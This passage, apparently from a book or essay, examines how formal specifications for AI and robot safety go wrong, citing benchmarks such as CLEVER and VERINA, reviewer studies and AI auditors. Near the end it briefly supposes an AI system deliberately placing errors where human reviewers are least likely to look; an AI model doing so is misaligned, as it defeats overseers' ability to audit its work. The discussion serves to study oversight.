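David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Sutton proposed another source of goals in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want AI agents to learn more from measurable consequences, such as exam results or a person's heart rate, than from people's opinions of what an agent proposes to do. Users would still guide the choice of measurements. If someone wants to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the mixture when the user is dissatisfied, so a little human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

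In Sutton's proposal, people still set the overall goal. It differs from guaranteed-safe AI mainly in when people correct mistakes. Silver and Sutton expect users to notice a bad reward and fix it gradually, much as people adjust the goals they set each other. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

Gradual correction suits rare accidents much less than it suits a fitness plan. Suppose people will accept one injury in a million robot shifts. A fleet of 100 robots that each work three shifts a day would take about nine years to complete a million shifts. If the robots were ten times as dangerous as agreed, they would injure someone about once a year, so users would get feedback slowly and only through injuries. For risks like this, someone has to state the limit in advance and check that the robots meet it without waiting for injuries.

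### A correct proof of the wrong claim

People can state a goal clearly in English and still get the formal version wrong. Suppose a program should sort a list of numbers, and its author writes the specification "no element of the output is larger than the next one". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no elements in the wrong order. Any proof checker will accept the one-line proof.

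Fixing the specification takes several attempts. Here the input is 3, 1, 2, and each row adds a requirement to the rows above it:

| The output must | Wrong outputs that still pass |
|---|---|
| be in ascending order | the empty list; 1, 2; 1, 1, 1; 4, 5, 6 |
| have as many elements as the input | 1, 1, 1; 4, 5, 6 |
| contain only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| contain each number as often as the input does | none |

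Experts can miss gaps in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements that appear in both lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it didn't require the result to include all the common elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

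An automated test found the gap. It starts with inputs whose correct outputs are known, and a good specification should accept all of these pairs. The test then alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. For the sorting example, it might change [1, 2, 3] into [], [1, 2], [1, 1, 1] and [2, 1, 3]. The specification in the first row of the table rejects only [2, 1, 3], so it scores 25 per cent, while all four requirements together score 100 per cent. The score depends on which wrong outputs the software tries, and the test can't be run without some known correct outputs.

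Lahiri considers this dependence the central difficulty, because only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. He gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another may want to drop the repeated number altogether, leaving 1, 3, 4. More computation can't reveal which result a particular user wants.

People who know exactly what they want can also misstate it in a formal language. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of mathematical conjectures in Lean, lists common causes of wrong statements. One is that subtraction between natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so $3 - 5$ is 0. A specification might require that a robot's remaining charge, minus the charge it needs to get home, never be negative. If both charges are natural numbers, every robot meets this requirement, including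 one with a flat battery.

### How often specifications are wrong

Two benchmarks test whether AI can write a Lean specification from an English description of a short programming task. *VERINA* (2025) contains 189 problems, and *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 161. The vericoding benchmark doesn't test this, because Bursuc and colleagues supplied all 12,504 specifications. Adding an English description made no significant difference to the language models' success rates. The English apparently helps little when a model has to satisfy a formula, which is a reason to worry about cases where the formula is wrong.

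In CLEVER, the AI's specification counts only if the AI can prove it equivalent to one that people wrote. The AI must also write a program and prove that the program meets the human-written specification. In the original tests, no method completed the whole task for more than one of the 161 problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) completed 59 with Claude Opus 4.6, though they also gave it better tools and more time.

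They then traced much of the shortfall in the score to the specifications people had written, which were arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 problems. Thakur and colleagues, who had described the benchmark as high-quality and curated, reviewed each finding and accepted them all. The benchmark's tasks are small functions like those in programming exercises. If careful specialists get half of these wrong, hand-written specifications are a weak standard for judging AI.

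In 48 of the 80 cases, the author had made a mistake with the Lean language. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For a warehouse robot, this would turn "if a person is near, the robot has stopped" into "a person is near and the robot has stopped", which no robot could satisfy when nobody is near. The remaining errors were mostly misreadings of the English description.

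By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an acceptable specification for 157 of the 161 problems in one run. The comparison isn't quite fair, because AI agents judged the specifications (although Sosso and colleagues inspected the judgements) and accepted any defensible reading of the English. It still suggests that an AI draft needn't be worse than a human one.

Proofs exposed only about half of the wrong specifications. For 34 of the others, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification. This happened more often when the error made the specification too weak, which is also the more dangerous kind of error. CLEVER's equivalence test had a similar weakness, because it counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one. This happened twice.

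More recent models do better on VERINA. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, tested whether specifications agreed with human-written ones on a set of test cases. These are the percentages that passed on the first attempt:

| Model | From the English description alone | With example inputs and outputs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.2 | 77.6 |
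| AuXSpec-27B | 84.5 | 91.9 |

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a few examples of what people wanted doubled its score. Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, AuXSpec-27B, to write specifications. They needed a quick way to score each attempt, but a computer can't directly run many Lean specifications, such as those that refer to every whole number. They therefore paired each specification with a second version that a computer can run on examples, and proved that the two versions agree for the problems in their data set. Training rewarded specifications that accepted correct outputs, rejected wrong ones and satisfied several AI judges. Within four attempts, the untrained model solved 22 per cent of the VERINA problems and the trained model solved 90.5 per cent.

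Sutton would expect this result, since a general method improved rapidly once it had an automatic score. However, the score depended on existing programs that gave the right answers. Nobody has a program that correctly labels advice as harmful or harmless, and if we had one, we would need the specification much less.

The automatic score also missed some errors. One of the researchers reviewed 300 problems that had passed every test and every AI judge, and found mistakes in 21. In nine of the 300, both versions of the specification contained the same misunderstanding, so proving that they agreed could not reveal it. Two of the researchers then reviewed 100 specifications that the trained models had written and the automatic checks had accepted, and confirmed 90. If a safety specification had 50 parts, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right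 would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent.

Mathematicians have had the same trouble with formal statements of theorems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) re-examined miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems. In one multiple-choice problem, the second and fourth terms of a geometric sequence are 2 and 6, and the task is to find a possible first term. The common ratio can be $\sqrt{3}$ or $-\sqrt{3}$, so there are two possible first terms, one of which is among the choices. The Lean version requires a proof that the first term must be one of the two. Both versions are correct and provable, but they are different problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an even smaller error, which an AI system caught. A formal version of one of Paul Erdős's problems required $m$ to be non-zero instead of $n$.

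### Whether people notice the errors

Few experiments have directly tested whether people can check formal specifications. *STL* (2023) reports one in which 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, looked at rules for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Participants had to decide whether an agent that followed the rules would stay safe and complete its task.

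Participants tended to approve the specifications, so they were more accurate on valid ones than on invalid ones, which a safety audit is meant to find. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, and overconfidence was especially common among people who knew formal methods. The paper concludes that its data do not support the belief that formal specifications are inherently interpretable enough for people to validate systems with them.

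A tendency to approve makes approval weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of drafts are wrong, and that a reviewer approves 90 per cent of the correct drafts and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of approved drafts that are wrong is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 14\%.$$

The review reduced the error rate from 20 per cent to 14 per cent. A second reviewer with the same habits, working independently, would reduce it only to about 10 per cent.

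Some practising engineers also find the work slow. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) surveyed people at Bosch, the German engineering company. Eighteen of 41 participants said that identifying inconsistent formal specifications was slow to some degree, and only seven said it was fast. The survey recorded their opinions and did not time the work. Most participants still thought formal verification would very probably or definitely make a system safer.

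People do better judging examples than formulas. Lahiri and his colleagues built a tool called TiCoder that uses a language model to write several candidate programs for the same request. It then finds inputs for which the programs give different outputs, and has the user judge which output is right. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, it might show the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the output 2, 2. A user who rejects that output has specified that the result shouldn't contain repeats, without reading any code or logic. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder.

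The study was small, used benchmark problems, and tested whether people could judge programs, not safety specifications. But the approach should carry over. An auditor who can't follow a page of temporal logic could still watch a simulated robot stop with a wheel on someone's foot and judge that unacceptable.

AI can help people write specifications too, according to *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026). Seven master's students each attempted six verification tasks in Dafny, half with an AI tool and half without. They succeeded more often and finished faster with the tool. However, every task came with assertions that would pass only if the specification was right. The students could therefore tell when they had made a mistake, which an auditor of a new safety specification often can't do.

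### When AI writes more than people can review

Ordinary software development gives some idea of what happens when AI multiplies the work that people have to check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them.

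By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, which, given the higher volume, implies that roughly nine times as many went without one. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving more without comment.

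This is close to what one would predict from Sutton's 2001 essay on verification for any system that relies on people to find its errors. But the code didn't obviously get worse. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have done the job well, or much of the earlier human review may have achieved little. The researchers warn that their measures miss many defects and long-term costs, and that they studied only one, unusually enthusiastic company.

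The encouraging part of this result may not apply to specifications. Users complain when a bad change breaks a program, and engineers reverse it. But if a specification leaves out a hazard, every proof still succeeds and every robot still passes, so nothing prompts anyone to recheck it. A company that let reviews of its safety specifications thin out in the same way might get no warning until an accident.

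Code reviewers already use AI to help them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79 per cent had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 25 per cent had used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Interviews suggested that they may have done so because the number of pull requests was growing.

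### Help from AI auditors

ARIA's programme is planning for this bottleneck. Ammann, who expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, wants tools that let a small team audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents. The tools would point people to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For a rule that the robot must stop when a person is within 1.5 metres, an edge case might be someone crouching behind a shelf. A counterexample might be a simulated run in which the robot obeys the rule but its load slides off onto the person. A hidden assumption might be that nobody in the warehouse rides a scooter. Ammann also wants tools that help people express goals they find hard to put into words. These are the programme's aims, and she doesn't claim it has achieved them.

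Some aids of this kind already exist. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) have one language model translate a formal specification back into plain English without access to the original request. A separate model then checks whether the translation and the request mean the same thing. Hiding the request matters because a translator that had read "sort the list" might describe a formula as sorting when it only requires ascending order. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) uses an AI auditor, with instructions to look for subtle errors and a suggestion to test definitions on special cases.

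AI auditors can find many errors in human-written specifications. GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 audited CLEVER separately. Between them, they flagged 77 of the 81 problems in which the final audit found an error in the human-written specification or its supporting definitions. They also raised false alarms on eight of the 80 sound specifications, though in five of these the human version was only one of several reasonable readings.

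AI judges also make mistakes. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked an AI judge's verdicts on whether specifications matched a program. The judge was right in 93 of 120 cases for the first version of a specification and in 109 of 120 for the final version. Of 30 edits the system had applied to the specification, five introduced false claims. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), work on another benchmark showed that running specifications on examples catches errors that AI judges miss.

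AI assistance answers the objection that human checking can't keep up, at least for errors that the assistant can demonstrate. If an AI auditor claims that a specification permits a collision and supplies the sequence of events, people can check the claim by replaying the sequence. As with a formal proof, they don't have to trust the auditor, and a larger search may find more such counterexamples without making any one of them harder to judge.

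When an auditor reports finding no problems, however, people can't confirm this without repeating the search, so they have to rely on the auditor's competence. This shifts the scaling problem from people to the auditor. Using several unrelated auditors would help, provided they don't all miss the same errors. People could also plant known errors in a specification and count how many an auditor finds, although this measures its performance only on the kinds of error they thought to plant. An AI system that set out to mislead people could put its errors where reviewers are least likely to look, so detection rates for honest mistakes would overstate how reliably deliberate ones would be caught.

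If a request is unclear in ten independent ways, each with two possible meanings, it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ readings. Nobody would want to compare 1,024 specifications, but a person can choose one by answering ten yes-or-no questions. The number of questions grows much more slowly than the number of readings, so people could direct a large amount of AI work with a few answers.

This works only if the assistant asks about every ambiguity that matters. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list all the reasonable readings of the CLEVER problems on which its guided attempt had failed to match the human version. The human-written specification was sound in 24 of these problems. Claude wrote up to four readings of each, but it could prove one of them equivalent to the human-written specification in only nine of the 24. A user who saw only those readings might have picked the closest one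 without learning that their own was missing.
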